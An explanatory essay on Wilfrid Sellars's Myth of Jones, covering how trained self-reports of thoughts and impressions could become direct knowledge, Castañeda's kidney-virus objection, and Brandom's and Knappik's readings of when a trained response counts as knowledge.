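# How people learn to report their own thoughts directly: Sellars's account of trained self-knowledge

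## The puzzle of inner episodes and the story of Jones

The Myth of Jones is a thought experiment about how people could have come to know their own thoughts. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars presented it in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), an essay that began as three lectures at the University of London in March of that year. He imagines a people who at first have words only for public things. One of them, Jones, invents words for thoughts as part of a theory about why others behave as they do, and his pupils later learn to apply those words to themselves without having to infer what they are thinking. If this could happen, then knowing one's own mind directly may be a skill that people learn from one another along with a shared language. Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, thought that no other "philosophical science fiction" of its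 half-century had mattered as much to the philosophy of mind or to epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

Suppose a woman at a bus stop thinks that it is about to rain. A thought, in Sellars's sense, is a datable episode of thinking that something is so. Hers lasts perhaps a second, while her belief that rain makes people wet has lasted since childhood. The thought is also an inner episode, which means that it happens in her and is not itself overt behaviour. If a friend asks what is on her mind, she can answer at once, "I was thinking that it's about to rain." This is a self-ascription, a statement in which a speaker ascribes a mental state to themselves. Her knowledge of the thought is non-inferential, which means that she has not reached it by reasoning from other beliefs, such as a belief that her hand is going to her umbrella. She may still have had to learn a good deal before she could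 have such knowledge. She also has privileged access to the thought, a way of knowing about it that her friend lacks. Her friend will normally take her word for it, and this standing presumption in favour of sincere speakers is called first-person authority.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, René Descartes took a person's knowledge of their own mind to be complete, immediate and beyond doubt, and knowledge of the physical world to rest on inference from it. Sellars accepts only the immediacy. On his view, each person has privileged access to a stream of thoughts, but this access is "by no means either invariable or infallible". People can have a thought without knowing it, and they can be wrong about what they are thinking. He also denies that knowing what one is thinking consists in hearing words or seeing pictures in one's mind. Such imagery may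 accompany thinking, but he does not identify the two.

### The puzzle

In section 45 of the essay, Sellars asks how episodes can be private, in that each person has privileged access to their own, and yet open to others, in that anyone can in principle know about anyone else's. He also puts the point in terms of the sentence "S has a toothache", which anybody can use to state a fact but only S can use to make a report. He finds this version useful but incomplete, because it leaves out that a toothache or a thought is something that happens.

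The puzzle is how a child could learn the concept of a thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a contrast with the word "cow", which an adult can teach by pointing to a cow, because teacher and child both see the animal. No adult can point to a child's thought. Sellars argues that the child cannot get the concept just by attending to the thought either, because noticing something as a thought already requires the concept. He holds the same view of colours, arguing that even the concept of red comes from a long training in which other people reinforce a child's responses to red things that everyone can see.

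The puzzle depends heavily on this premise, and it will not arise in this form for a reader who thinks that an infant can notice its own hunger as hunger. Sellars later relaxed a related claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* reports that he tied the ability to think closely to having language in the 1956 essay, but allowed in later papers that animals represent objects as being one way or another and draw simple inferences, such as from smoke to fire. Granting animals thoughts about smoke does not yet grant them thoughts about their own thoughts, which are what the puzzle concerns.

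### Two answers that Sellars rejects

One traditional answer is that simply having a thought is enough to know that one has it, and to recognize it as a thought. On this view, people don't need public teaching to acquire the concept of a thought. According to *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*, a short reconstruction of the reasoning, Descartes held that God gives each mind such concepts from the start, while the empiricists who followed him held that people abstract them from their own experience.

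Sellars regards both as versions of what he calls the Given, supposed knowledge that supports other knowledge without depending on any. He argues that nothing can meet both conditions. A state can support a belief only if it has the form of a claim, which is true or false and could serve as a premise. But making a claim requires classifying things, and on Sellars's account a person can do that only by knowing other things as well. A bare sensation requires no other knowledge because it isn't a claim, but for the same reason it can't support a belief.

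Sellars shows how the trouble arises with a set of three propositions about sensing a patch of red:

- To sense a red patch is to know, without inference, that it is red.
- The ability to sense red patches is unlearned.
- The ability to know that something is of a certain kind is learned.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. Philosophers who believed in the Given wanted the first two, and most of them, as empiricists, were strongly inclined to accept the third. The same conflict faces anyone who says that having a thought is enough to know that one has it. The woman at the bus stop has to know her episode as a thought, and as a thought about rain, which requires classifying it. Sellars finds fault with each candidate for the Given that he examines, but this is not a complete refutation, because no list of candidates is exhaustive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes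 that he has shifted the burden of proof to the Given's defenders.

The other answer removes the private side of the puzzle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle analysed talk of the mind as talk of behaviour and of dispositions to behave. On this approach, to say that the woman thinks it will rain is to say, for example, that she will move under the shelter, or would answer "yes" if someone asked her whether rain was coming. Ryle held that looking for a hidden episode behind these facts is a category mistake, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not. Sellars illustrates the mistake with firewood. A log's inflammability is not a secret burning that becomes visible when someone puts the log on the fire.

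Sellars accepts the example but denies that it covers every case. Air that looks still consists of molecules in violent motion, and a physicist who speaks of their unseen collisions makes no category mistake. He also suspects that the behavioural analysis is circular. Moving under the shelter shows intelligence only if the woman does it because she thinks the shelter will keep her dry, so the explanation has to use the word "thinks" again. Sellars calls this an "uncomfortable feeling" and does not develop it into a proof. His case against Ryle depends more on showing that there is a better account.

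### The story

Sellars sets his story in an imaginary prehistory where people speak what he calls a Rylean language. Its basic descriptive words cover public properties of public objects in space and time. It has no word for a thought, but its speakers can say what would happen under given conditions, so they can describe each other's dispositions in as much detail as Ryle could want. They can also discuss what utterances mean and whether they are true, and they have begun to make rough theories that explain what they observe by things they do not observe.

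Jones then enters the story, wanting to explain why people act intelligently even when they are silent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone changing a kitchen tap, who reads the instructions aloud, announces the next step and then works silently for a while. The talk seemed to guide the work, but the person works just as well without it. Jones proposes that an inner process underlies the behaviour in both cases, and that speech, when it occurs, is the last stage of this process. He models the inner episodes on speech and calls them thoughts.

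A model needs a commentary that limits the comparison, and Sellars gives one for Jones's "inner speech". Thoughts are like speech in having meaning, so a thought can be about the rain, as a remark can. But inner speech involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound, and it is not verbal imagery, since Jones does not yet have the concept of an image. Jones has no opinion on what thoughts consist of, and they may turn out to be events in the brain. Triplett and deVries, in *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?* (2006), argue that it is not circular to explain speech by something so like speech, since physicists likewise explain how billiard balls behave by tiny corpuscles modelled on solid balls.

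The people in the story already have thoughts before Jones gives them the concept of a thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought comes before language in the order of being, since thinking normally produces speech, but language comes first in the order of knowing, since people understand what it is for a remark to mean something before they understand what it is for a thought to do so.

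Jones teaches the others to use his theory on each other. In section 59 Sellars follows two of them, Tom and Dick. Tom watches Dick and concludes from his behaviour, "Dick is thinking that p", where p is whatever Dick has in mind. Dick can use the same evidence to conclude, "I am thinking that p." At this stage both men know Dick's thoughts in the same way, from his behaviour. But it turns out that Jones can train Dick, by approving and disapproving of what he says, to give fairly reliable descriptions of his thoughts without observing his own behaviour. The language of the theory then has what Sellars calls "a reporting role", because Dick applies it directly in response to the thought itself. The people begin to speak of the privileged access that each of them has to their own thoughts.

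Sellars's solution to the puzzle is that the word "thought" is public because people learned it as a word for something in others, on evidence everyone could see. Its private use came later and depends on the public one. Overt behaviour remains evidence for Dick's thoughts even after he can report them without it, so thoughts are private but do not have what Sellars calls "absolute privacy".

Jones then does the same for sensations, with a different model. To explain how a person can seem to see a red triangle when there is none, he supposes that the person is in an inner state that resembles a red, triangular object in certain respects. Sellars keeps this part of the story separate because he thinks philosophers have gone wrong by treating thoughts and sensations as one kind of thing.

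### "Theoretical" and "observational"

Sellars argues that thoughts can be real, and not just convenient fictions or guesses, even if a theory introduces them. He relies on a general point about science. A term is theoretical if people apply it by inference from what they observe, and observational if they can apply it without inference. Physicists, for example, introduced the theoretical term "molecule" to explain the pressure, volume and temperature of gases, and applied it by inference from what they could measure. Some philosophers of his day concluded that molecules were devices for calculation, less real than tables and chairs. Sellars thinks they mistook a difference in method for a difference between kinds of thing. How people apply a term doesn't settle whether it names something real, and a theory good enough to accept gives people good reason to believe in the things it introduces.

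It follows that a term can change from theoretical to observational while the thing it names stays the same. A trained physicist looks into a cloud chamber, a device in which passing particles leave trails of vapour, and sees the track of an alpha particle where a visitor sees a wisp of mist. Triplett and deVries give the example of a Renaissance astronomer who first has to follow Galileo's reasoning to identify the moons of Jupiter and later recognises the same moons at a glance. Similarly, Dick's thoughts do not become more real, or turn into a different sort of episode, once he can report them. Sellars took them to be real causes of intelligent behaviour throughout, although some later philosophers drew from his story the idea that thoughts might belong to a false theory.

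Even so, Sellars refuses to say outright that concepts of thinking are theoretical concepts, calling that statement "incorrect" in section 51 and "most misleading" in section 59. The word "theoretical" fits only the stage at which Jones's pupils can infer thoughts but have not yet learned to report them. Taken literally, it would imply that everyone has to deduce what they are thinking from what they do. Sellars claims only that the contrast between theoretical and observational language helps to explain what sort of concepts these are.

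### What kind of claim the story makes

Sellars opposes the view that people *can* get concepts of mental states only from direct acquaintance with their own. Because this is a claim about what must be so, one coherent account of another way is enough to defeat it. His main argument therefore does not need the story of Jones to be true, and he does not offer it as history. *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* lays out the reasoning in this form and adds that the alternative must be coherent and also have some plausibility as a story about human beings. Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates the reasoning as a conditional. If a certain community, with certain conceptual resources, learned a certain theory and went through a certain training, its members would acquire the concept of a thought.

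Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that people could discuss what utterances mean before they had the concept of a thought. Roderick Chisholm, in letters to Sellars soon after the essay appeared, maintained that all talk of meaning tacitly refers to thoughts. If he is right, people who can discuss meaning already have the concept that Jones is supposed to give them, and the story assumes what it sets out to explain. Sellars replied that one can analyse statements about meaning without mentioning thoughts, as statements about how words function, and his possibility proof depends on that reply.

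Timm Triplett raises a different objection in his dialogue with Willem deVries. He grants for the sake of argument that the story is coherent, but doubts that real people could be like the people in it. Anyone who has felt a burn, he says, knows why the hand jumps back from the fire. DeVries answers that the hand starts to move before the pain registers. Triplett accepts this for reflexes and turns to hunger, which builds up slowly. His objection is stronger against the story's account of sensations than against its account of thoughts, which Sellars does not count as felt experiences.

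In section 63, the last of the essay, Sellars asks whether his myth is really a myth, and invites the reader to recognise Jones as "Man himself in the middle of his journey" from the cave to the laboratory. Triplett and deVries read the passage as describing an actual stage in the growth of human self-awareness. On the more cautious reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars was asking what entitles people to use psychological concepts, and was not doing empirical psychology. This reading fits the argument better, since the essay contains no evidence about prehistory. It implies that Sellars has shown, at most, that self-knowledge could be learned, and whether anyone actually learned it in something like Jones's way remains an open question. Developmental psychologists later took up a version of that question, and some, partly under Sellars's influence, proposed that young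 children acquire something like a theory of mind and learn to apply it to themselves as well as to other people.

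## How training turns an inference into a direct report

Sellars briefly describes Dick's training in section 59. If Dick glances at a dark sky and starts dragging drying animal skins under cover, Tom can infer that Dick is thinking that it is about to rain. Dick can infer the same about himself by noticing his own glance and hurry. Dick may have more evidence than Tom, because he is always present when he acts, but it is the same kind of evidence.

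When Dick says that he is having a particular thought, Jones now applauds if Dick's behaviour strongly supports the statement and frowns if it doesn't. Sellars writes that after enough of this training, Dick can report his thoughts without having to observe his own behaviour.

Dick says the same words before and after the training, but their cause changes. At first he observes his own behaviour and infers a thought that would explain it. Later the thought itself causes him to say them.

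Jones cannot observe Dick's thoughts, so he compares Dick's statements about them with Dick's behaviour and approves when the two match. Knappik points out in *Sellars on Self-Knowledge* that Dick had already learned to match his statements to his behaviour when he was still inferring his thoughts, and that Sellars does not make clear in the essay how the later training differs. Approval for statements that fit the evidence might only teach Dick to observe his own behaviour more closely.

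The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda pressed Sellars on this point in a letter of 6 March 1961, asking how anyone could make such statements correctly without observing their own behaviour (quoted in Lehrer 2012, *The Unity of the Manifest and Scientific Image by Self-Representation*). He suspected that Sellars would have to fall back on thoughts whose mere occurrence entails that the thinker knows about them. That would be a case of the Given, which Sellars had set out to refute.

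### The virus in the kidney

Sellars described the training more fully in a letter of 14 November 1961. Knappik prints the year as 1969, apparently by a slip, since a list of Sellars's writings, *The Philosophical Works of Wilfrid Sellars including Philosophical Correspondences and Letters*, dates the whole exchange to 1961–1962. The letter takes up an example of Castañeda's, in which Dick learns to report that he has a colony of viruses in his kidney. The procedure has six steps:

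1. The trainers ask Dick to say "I am in state φ" every two minutes or so, where φ is the state of having the viruses.
2. Sometimes Dick is in this state and sometimes he isn't.
3. The trainers find out which by observing his symptoms and applying a well-confirmed theory.
4. They put Dick in a position where he cannot observe the symptoms.
5. They reward him if he says the sentence when he is in the state, and give him a mild shock if he says it when he is not.
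6. For some states, "but by no means for all", this produces a connection between being in the state and saying so.

The fourth step, which does not appear in the essay, answers the difficulty about what Dick is learning. As long as Dick can see his symptoms, he can earn his rewards by reading them as the trainers do. Once the trainers hide the symptoms from him, he can do better than chance only if the virus affects what he says by some other route, which the rewards then strengthen. According to Knappik, successful training leaves a direct causal link between the state and the report, with no observation of symptoms in between.

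Sellars does not explain how anyone would hide a person's behaviour from them in the case of thoughts, but some of it is already hidden in everyday life. Dick cannot see his own face, and Jones may base his verdict on something Dick does a minute after speaking. If Dick says he is thinking about the rain and only afterwards goes to fetch the skins, he cannot have used the fetching as a cue.

Because of the sixth step, nobody can know in advance whether the training will work. If the viruses make no difference to anything that affects Dick's speech, no number of rewards and shocks will teach him to report them. Sellars hints at this in section 59, where he says it "turns out" that Dick can learn to report his thoughts, and adds "need it have?" Lehrer takes the aside to mean that having thoughts does not guarantee the ability to report them. On this reading, Sellars can reject Castañeda's suggestion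 that he needs thoughts that a person cannot have without knowing about them.

Thoughts seem better suited to this training than viruses because, on Jones's theory, they already cause speech. A person who thinks that it is about to rain tends to say "It's about to rain." The training has to get the same state to produce a different sentence. Knappik adds that Sellars, in a letter of 8 December 1961, allowed the people in the story some non-inferential self-knowledge even before Jones. They knew directly what they were saying and what they were disposed to say. Dick therefore starts with some direct knowledge of himself, although he does not yet have the concept of a thought.

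### An illustration with a hundred trials

The trainers reward Dick when they judge from the symptoms that he is right, although Sellars writes in his fifth step as if they reward him for being right. The following illustrative numbers, which are not from Sellars, show why the difference matters.

Suppose Jones trains Dick over 100 trials, and Dick has the virus on 50 of them. On each trial Dick answers yes or no, and Jones approves if the answer matches his own verdict. Jones's verdict is right 80% of the time, whether or not the virus is present. He therefore says yes on 40 of the 50 trials with the virus and on 10 of the 50 without it.

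| What Dick's answers follow | Approvals | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| The symptoms, read as Jones reads them | 100 | 80 |
| The virus itself | 80 | 100 |
| Nothing (Dick always says yes) | 50 | 50 |

If Dick can see the symptoms, his best policy is to copy Jones's reading of them, because he then wins approval every time, including the 20 times when both of them are wrong. If he detected the virus itself, all his answers would be true, but Jones would frown at 20 of them. The training therefore rewards Dick for continuing to infer from visible symptoms and would penalise a more accurate direct report.

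Hiding the symptoms reverses this. Dick can no longer copy Jones, and he can't predict Jones's errors if they follow nothing else he can detect. The most approval he can then get is 80, by tracking the virus. Jones has the same theory and makes the same mistakes in both cases, so a different policy gets the most approval only because the symptoms are hidden.

This works even if Dick tracks the virus imperfectly. If his answers are true on a share *a* of the trials, and his errors are unrelated to Jones's, he wins approval on a share 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*). The first term covers the trials on which both are right, and the second those on which both are wrong. The sum simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6*a*, so approval rises with accuracy. At 80% accuracy, which matches Jones's, Dick wins approval on 68% of trials, and at 90% he wins it on 74%, so the rewards still favour improvement after he becomes more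 accurate than Jones.

At 90% accuracy, Dick and Jones will disagree on 26 trials, and Dick will be right on 18 of them. Jones could not discover this from the symptoms he has been using, since they are what mislead him. He would need further evidence, such as a laboratory test for the virus or, for thoughts, more of Dick's behaviour over a longer time. That evidence would give him good reason to start taking Dick's word over his own reading of the symptoms.

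Tripodi asks how Jones can train Dick to respond reliably to a thought when Jones himself sometimes mistakes one thought for another. The illustration partly answers this, because scattered errors lower Dick's approval without teaching him to respond to something else. Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem. Suppose that running uphill gives Dick the same flush as the virus, and that this accounts for all 10 of Jones's false alarms. Dick cannot see the flush, but he can feel that he has been running, and he has run only on those 10 trials. If he says yes whenever he has the virus or has just been running, Jones will approve 90 of his answers, and 90 of his answers will be true. That is ten more approvals and ten fewer true answers than if he tracked the virus alone. Hiding the symptoms that Jones uses is therefore not enough if Dick can detect something else that regularly misleads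 Jones.

### What "respond" means

In his first reply to Castañeda, on 3 April 1961, Sellars wrote that the core of Dick's learning is acquiring a tendency to "respond" to his thought that p by saying "I am thinking that p". He added that everything depended on the word "respond", a technical term he took from learning theory, the branch of psychology that studied how reward and punishment shape behaviour. In this sense, a rat responds to a light by pressing a lever if earlier rewards have made the light cause it to press, and it doesn't have to describe the light to itself first.

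Likewise, Dick does not first notice his thought, recognise it as a thought about rain and then look for words to describe it. If he had to, the training would depend on the awareness that Sellars wants it to explain. Castañeda's virus example helps here because few readers will suppose that Dick was dimly aware of his viruses all along and lacked only the word for them.

In section 58, Sellars says that speech expresses thought, but he warns against taking this to mean that speakers use words as instruments to convey their thoughts, as someone moves an arm to carry out an intention. People sometimes choose their words for a purpose, but in the basic case a thought leads directly to speech. Dick's "I am thinking that it is about to rain" can come about in this way too.

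Sellars took the term "conditioned response" from psychologists who used it more narrowly than he did. Tripodi quotes him as explaining that American psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of the time, normally used it only when both the stimulus and the response were observable. Sellars blamed this on their reluctance to talk about unobservable processes inside the organism. In Dick's case the stimulus is a thought, which Jones knows about only through his theory. Sellars was willing to say "associative connection" instead, but he wanted to keep the idea of a link that training sets up and that is not itself a piece of reasoning.

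The word also explains why the access is privileged. Dick's thought can lead him to speak in this way, but it has no such direct effect on Tom, who has to go by what he sees and hears. Sellars thinks this just happens to be true of our world. In the letter of 3 April he remarks that "worlds are possible in which this is not the case", so that one person might respond directly to another's thoughts. Dick's access is privileged because only he has the right causal connection to his thoughts. Sellars's account doesn't require a special kind of object that only one person could ever know.

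A parrot could acquire this kind of trained response, so Sellars adds conditions on what the speaker must understand for the response to count as knowledge.

### How spoken reports lead to silent ones

People do not announce every thought they have, and they can know what they are thinking without saying so. Sellars accounts for this with what he calls a meta-thought, a thought that one is having a certain thought. In the letter of 3 April he draws a small diagram with arrows, which amounts to this:

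thought that p → meta-thought "I am thinking that p" → spoken statement "I am thinking that p"

Knappik explains that the middle stage follows from Jones's theory, on which the immediate cause of a statement is a thought with the same content. The remark "It is about to rain" comes from the thought that it is about to rain, so the remark "I am thinking that it is about to rain" must come from the thought that one is thinking this. When Jones trains Dick to make the second remark, he is also training him to have the meta-thought that produces it. If Dick then says nothing, the meta-thought occurs without the remark.

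Sellars says in section 58 that Jones's theory is compatible with the idea that people learn to think as they learn to speak, and that they can think silently only once they can speak well aloud. Silent self-knowledge would likewise come after spoken self-description. This order matters for the training because Jones can't applaud a meta-thought that Dick keeps to himself.

In a letter of 11 March 1962, Sellars wrote that a person learns to react with a meta-thought when, and only when, they have the corresponding thought, other things being equal. This connection is stronger than is necessary for his account. Taken strictly, it would lead to an endless series, because each meta-thought is also a thought and would trigger another about itself. It would also be hard to reconcile with Sellars's view that people can have thoughts without knowing it. Knappik suggests a milder version, on which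 a thought normally triggers a meta-thought whenever the question arises whether one is having it. Dick may think about the rain without having a meta-thought, but he will have one if a friend asks what is on his mind.

Lehrer offers a more ambitious reading of the diagram, first developed with David Stern. He proposes that the meta-thought contains the original thought, which serves as a sample of its kind. A tailor can show a customer what Harris Tweed is by holding up a piece of it, which then stands for all cloth of that kind, including itself. Similarly, Dick's thought about rain would help to represent itself within his meta-thought. This would explain why people so seldom mistake what their thoughts are about. Lehrer adds that the process could still fail, since it depends on a human capacity and not on logic. But the diagram does not require this reading. An arrow from a cause to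 its effect normally joins two separate events, and Sellars's account of the training works equally well if the thought and the meta-thought are separate.

### Reports of sense impressions

In sections 60 to 62 Sellars retells the story for sense impressions, such as the impression of a red triangle. When Dick looks at a white triangle under a red lamp, it looks red to him, though he may know that it isn't. Jones explains such cases by supposing that Dick is in the same kind of inner state as someone who sees a triangle that really is red. He calls this state an impression and takes it to be the end result of physical things acting on the eye.

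As before, Jones teaches the theory to the others, who at first use it to infer what impressions people are having. He then trains them to say "I have the impression of a red triangle" when, and only when, they have that impression according to the theory.

The two stories use different models. Jones models thoughts on speech, so he can describe them as being about something and as true or false. He models impressions on physical objects, and imagines that something like a red, triangular wafer occurs inside the person who sees. As with inner speech, he limits the comparison. The impression is a state of Dick. It is not really red or triangular, and Dick does not look at it. Impressions resemble physical objects mainly in how they are related to one another. For example, an impression of red is more like an impression of orange than an impression of blue, just as the colour red is more like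 orange than blue. An impression makes no claim, so unlike a thought, it cannot be true or false.

The evidence for impressions also differs from the evidence for thoughts. When Dick first inferred his thoughts, he used behaviour that Tom could see as well as he could. By the time Jones introduces impressions, people can already report their thoughts, which in Jones's theory include perceptual episodes such as seeing that a table is brown. Sellars notes that the evidence for an impression therefore includes how things look to the person, as well as what the person does. Dick can directly report that there looks to him to be a red triangle, and use that as evidence. Tom has to rely on Dick's behaviour, including what Dick tells him. Dick therefore has an advantage over Tom even before he learns to report his impressions directly.

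This makes it harder to apply the lesson of the kidney virus. The trainers could hide Dick's symptoms from him, but nobody can hide from him how things look to him. Sellars does not say how the training overcomes this problem. Practice might shorten the inference until Dick no longer makes it. Lehrer compares a similar change to learning to type, where beginners have to work out which key to strike but later no longer need to. But the resulting report might still be a response to how things look rather than to the impression itself. In everyday cases the difference would be hard to notice, because on Jones's theory the impression is part of what makes things look as they do.

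Sellars insists that talk of impressions is more than a code for talk of how things look, because it explains why there looks to Dick to be a red triangle when there is none. He also says that people came to notice their impressions by learning this language. They did not notice them first and then find words for them, just as physicists did not notice molecules first and then devise a vocabulary. This claim is bolder for impressions than for thoughts, since many readers will feel that they noticed colours and pains in their own experience long before anyone taught them a theory.

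### What stays public

Dick's behaviour is still evidence of what he is thinking after the training. Sellars says this is "built into the very logic" of concepts such as thought and impression, and he compares it with how the observable behaviour of a gas is evidence about its molecules. Someone who denied that pressure or temperature could ever be evidence about molecules would not be using the physicist's concept of a molecule. Similarly, someone who denied that behaviour could ever count for or against a claim about a person's thoughts would not be using the concept of thought that Jones taught.

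The training works only because Dick's thoughts show in his behaviour, which lets Jones know, at least most of the time, when to applaud and when to frown. If thoughts were absolutely private, with no sign of them in behaviour, Jones's approval would be random and Dick could learn nothing from it. Sellars credits Skinner and the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Ludwig Wittgenstein with stressing that people learn language in the company of others. He takes his story to show that people can learn language this way and still have inner episodes that only they can report directly.

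Evidence from behaviour does not always outweigh the report. In the virus illustration, the pupil became more accurate than the teacher, and a community that learned this would be right to rely on the pupil in most disputes. But others can still dispute a report. If Dick says he is thinking that it is about to rain, and then carries the skins back out and settles down beside them, Tom has reason to doubt him, even though Dick did not consult his own behaviour before he spoke.

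## What makes a trained response count as knowledge

An owner could teach a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be right as often as a person, but few people would say that it knows what colour anything is. Similarly, if Jones has only trained Dick to say a certain sentence whenever he has a certain thought, Dick may know no more about his thoughts than the parrot knows about colours.

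Sellars accepted part of the comparison. In his letter to Castañeda of 3 April 1961, which Knappik quotes, he contrasts a person who says "I have the thought that p" merely because of training with one who says it out of direct self-knowledge. Both statements are conditioned responses. But Sellars writes that when the statement expresses knowledge, the conditioning is "caught up in a conceptual framework". To explain this, he refers Castañeda to his own account of how people know what they see.

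### Reliability and understanding

That account is in sections 32 to 38 of the 1956 essay, where Sellars asks how someone who says "This is green" can express knowledge without having inferred it. He starts with the proposal that the statement expresses knowledge if it comes from a tendency to say "This is green" when, and only when, one is looking at something green in standard conditions. The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price had criticised this as the "thermometer view", since a thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings.

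Sellars thinks the proposal must clear two hurdles. First, a report that expresses knowledge must have authority, meaning that one can infer from the report that something green is there. A reliable tendency is enough for that, and a thermometer has one too. Second, the speaker must recognise this authority. They have to know that their saying "This is green" in standard conditions is a reliable sign of something green. Sellars calls this second hurdle the decisive one, and neither the thermometer nor the parrot can clear it.

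In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom describes the two parts somewhat differently. One is a reliable disposition to respond differently to different things, which people share with parrots, thermostats and even iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The other is the ability to take part in giving and asking for reasons. A parrot that says "red" does not treat the word as following from "scarlet", implying "coloured" or ruling out "green". A person who says "That's red" makes a claim they may have to defend, and knows roughly what would count for and against it.

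Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who says the house is on fire. Adults usually don't take this as a claim, because the child doesn't know what would follow from it or what would be evidence for it. If a five-year-old says the same thing, they may ask her how she knows and what they should do. Brandom thinks there is no exact point at which a child understands enough. The community decides when to hold a speaker responsible, much as it decides how old someone must be to sign a binding contract.

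An adult can also have the reliable disposition without the understanding. Brandom imagines learning to say "ping" for broken pieces of Toltec pottery and "pong" for Aztec ones, with no idea what distinguishes them. Other people could use him as an instrument for classifying pots, but he would not be reporting anything. The same would be true of Dick if he learned to say "I am in state φ" whenever he had the kidney virus, but knew nothing else about φ.

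Dick's reports of his thoughts are different because he learned Jones's theory before the training began, so the training gives him a new way to arrive at claims he already understands. He knows that someone who thinks it is about to rain will tend to bring in the animal skins, and that leaving them out is evidence against their thinking so. He also knows that he can think it is about to rain even if the day stays dry, and that Tom can make the same claim about him by saying "Dick is thinking that it is about to rain."

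This is why Dick's report can be non-inferential and still depend on inference. He does not reach it by reasoning, but he understands it only because he knows how it bears on other claims. Brandom holds that this is true of every report, including reports of one's own mental states.

Brandom's requirement is still weaker than Sellars's. As deVries and Coates put it, Sellars requires the speaker to know that the utterance is a reliable symptom of what it reports. The five-year-old may understand a good deal about fires without having a view on how reliable her reports of them are. She would then satisfy Brandom's condition but not Sellars's.

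### The inference behind a self-report

Someone who knows their reports are reliable can treat having made a report as evidence that it is true. Suppose a woman says "Here is a red apple" in good light. She can reason that because she said this in standard conditions, there is good reason to believe a red apple is in front of her. Sellars calls this a trans-level inference, because it goes from a fact about a report to the likely truth of what the report says.

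To make such an inference, people have to know which conditions are standard. Sellars illustrates how they might learn this with a story, retold in Lim's *Justification of Inner Episodes* (2014). John sells neckties in a shop that has just installed electric lighting. He describes one tie as green, but his neighbour Jim takes it outside, where John sees that it is blue. John eventually learns not to trust his first response under the new lamps, and in the shop he says only that the tie looks green. Besides learning about ties, he has learned something about when his own reports are reliable.

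Sellars set out the corresponding inference for thoughts in his letter of 8 December 1961. Knappik divides it into two premises and a conclusion:

1. The thought that I am thinking that p has occurred to me.
2. My rationality is not at present massively impaired.
3. Therefore, I am thinking that p.

The first premise is that a meta-thought has just occurred. The inference is supposed to support a claim that could have been false, and Sellars seems to have worded the premise this way to avoid a trivial kind of self-knowledge. In one sense, thinking "I am thinking that it is raining" always makes it true, because the words "it is raining" are part of the thought. But people can have those words in mind without thinking that it is raining, as they do when they think "It is raining or snowing."

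The second premise rules out extreme madness, in which, Sellars says, apparent thoughts are only "mental noise". He appears to think that people can easily know that this premise is true, since anyone whose rationality had broken down so badly would not be having real thoughts. The premise excludes much less than John's rule about lighting does. A tired or distracted person is not mad but may still be wrong about what they are thinking, so the conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. Knappik reports that another commentator, Johannes Haag, would weaken the conclusion to "There is good reason to believe that I am thinking that p." This fits Sellars's view that people can be wrong about their thoughts, although Sellars wrote the stronger version.

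The inference also relies on a general principle about the person who makes it. Other things being equal, and unless their rationality is massively impaired, they have the thought that they are thinking that p only when they are thinking that p. Successful training makes this principle true of Dick. A similar principle could be true of a parrot's response to red things, but Dick must also know that the principle is true of him. In his letter of 11 March 1962, Sellars wrote that the conditioned person "comes to conceive of himself as so conditioned".

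Sellars did not say how Dick finds this out. Knappik reconstructs an answer from Sellars's views on rationality. Rational people correct their own judgements, which requires knowing what those judgements are. Behaviour doesn't always reveal them, so people need some direct knowledge of their thoughts, and they learn to rely on it as they become rational. The philosophers Sydney Shoemaker and Tyler Burge linked rationality and self-knowledge in a similar way in the 1990s. Knappik acknowledges that the link is disputable, citing Uwe Peters's work on autism for the objection that people can be rational in important ways without being able to know their own minds.

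Even if rationality requires a reliable connection between thoughts and meta-thoughts, it may not follow that rational people know about it. Reasoning also requires memory that works, but people could reason before anyone had studied how reliable memory is.

The 1956 essay suggests a simpler answer, that Dick can learn from past cases how reliable he is. Sellars says that someone who knows by observation that a thing is green must be able to cite earlier occasions as evidence that their reports of green things are reliable. This seems to lead to a regress, because they would have needed knowledge on those earlier occasions, and therefore even earlier evidence. Sellars replies that they only have to know now, and not at the time, that the earlier events took place. A child's first utterances of "green" can be mere responses, and years later she can count them as evidence.

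It is not obvious that people can remember facts they did not know at the time. But Dick doesn't need this reply as much as a small child does. Before Jones trained him, he could observe what people said and did, and he knew what he was saying. So during his training he can notice how often his later behaviour confirms his reports.

### Being able to infer without inferring

Sellars requires only that Dick be able to make this inference. If Dick had to make it every time, he would not know his thoughts directly. To call a state knowledge, Sellars says in section 36, is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Dick has to be able to defend his report if someone challenges it, but he need not have used that defence to arrive at the report.

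Sellars made the same point about perception in a lecture published in 1975, which Maitra quotes in *Externalism & Self-Knowledge* (2014). The man who reports a red apple did not infer that it was there when he first reported it, but he does infer it when he justifies the report. Brandom gives the example of a physicist who sees a particle called a mu-meson in a cloud chamber and reports it at once. If a colleague doubts her, she may point to the hooked shape of the vapour trail. Her answer supports the report, but it does not show that she reasoned from the trail when she made it.

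On 17 January 1962 Castañeda objected that the trans-level inference leads to a regress. Its first premise is that a certain meta-thought has occurred, and Dick needs some justification for believing that too. He would have to infer it from the further premise that he has had the thought that this meta-thought has occurred. That premise would need the same kind of justification, and so on.

Sellars answered that he had never required anyone to draw these inferences, only to be able to draw them. Knappik shows that this answer works on only one reading of "able". It fails on a common reading, in which someone is able to draw an inference if they already know its premises. Dick would then need infinitely many beliefs about his own thoughts before he could know that he was thinking about rain, which is impossible for a finite mind.

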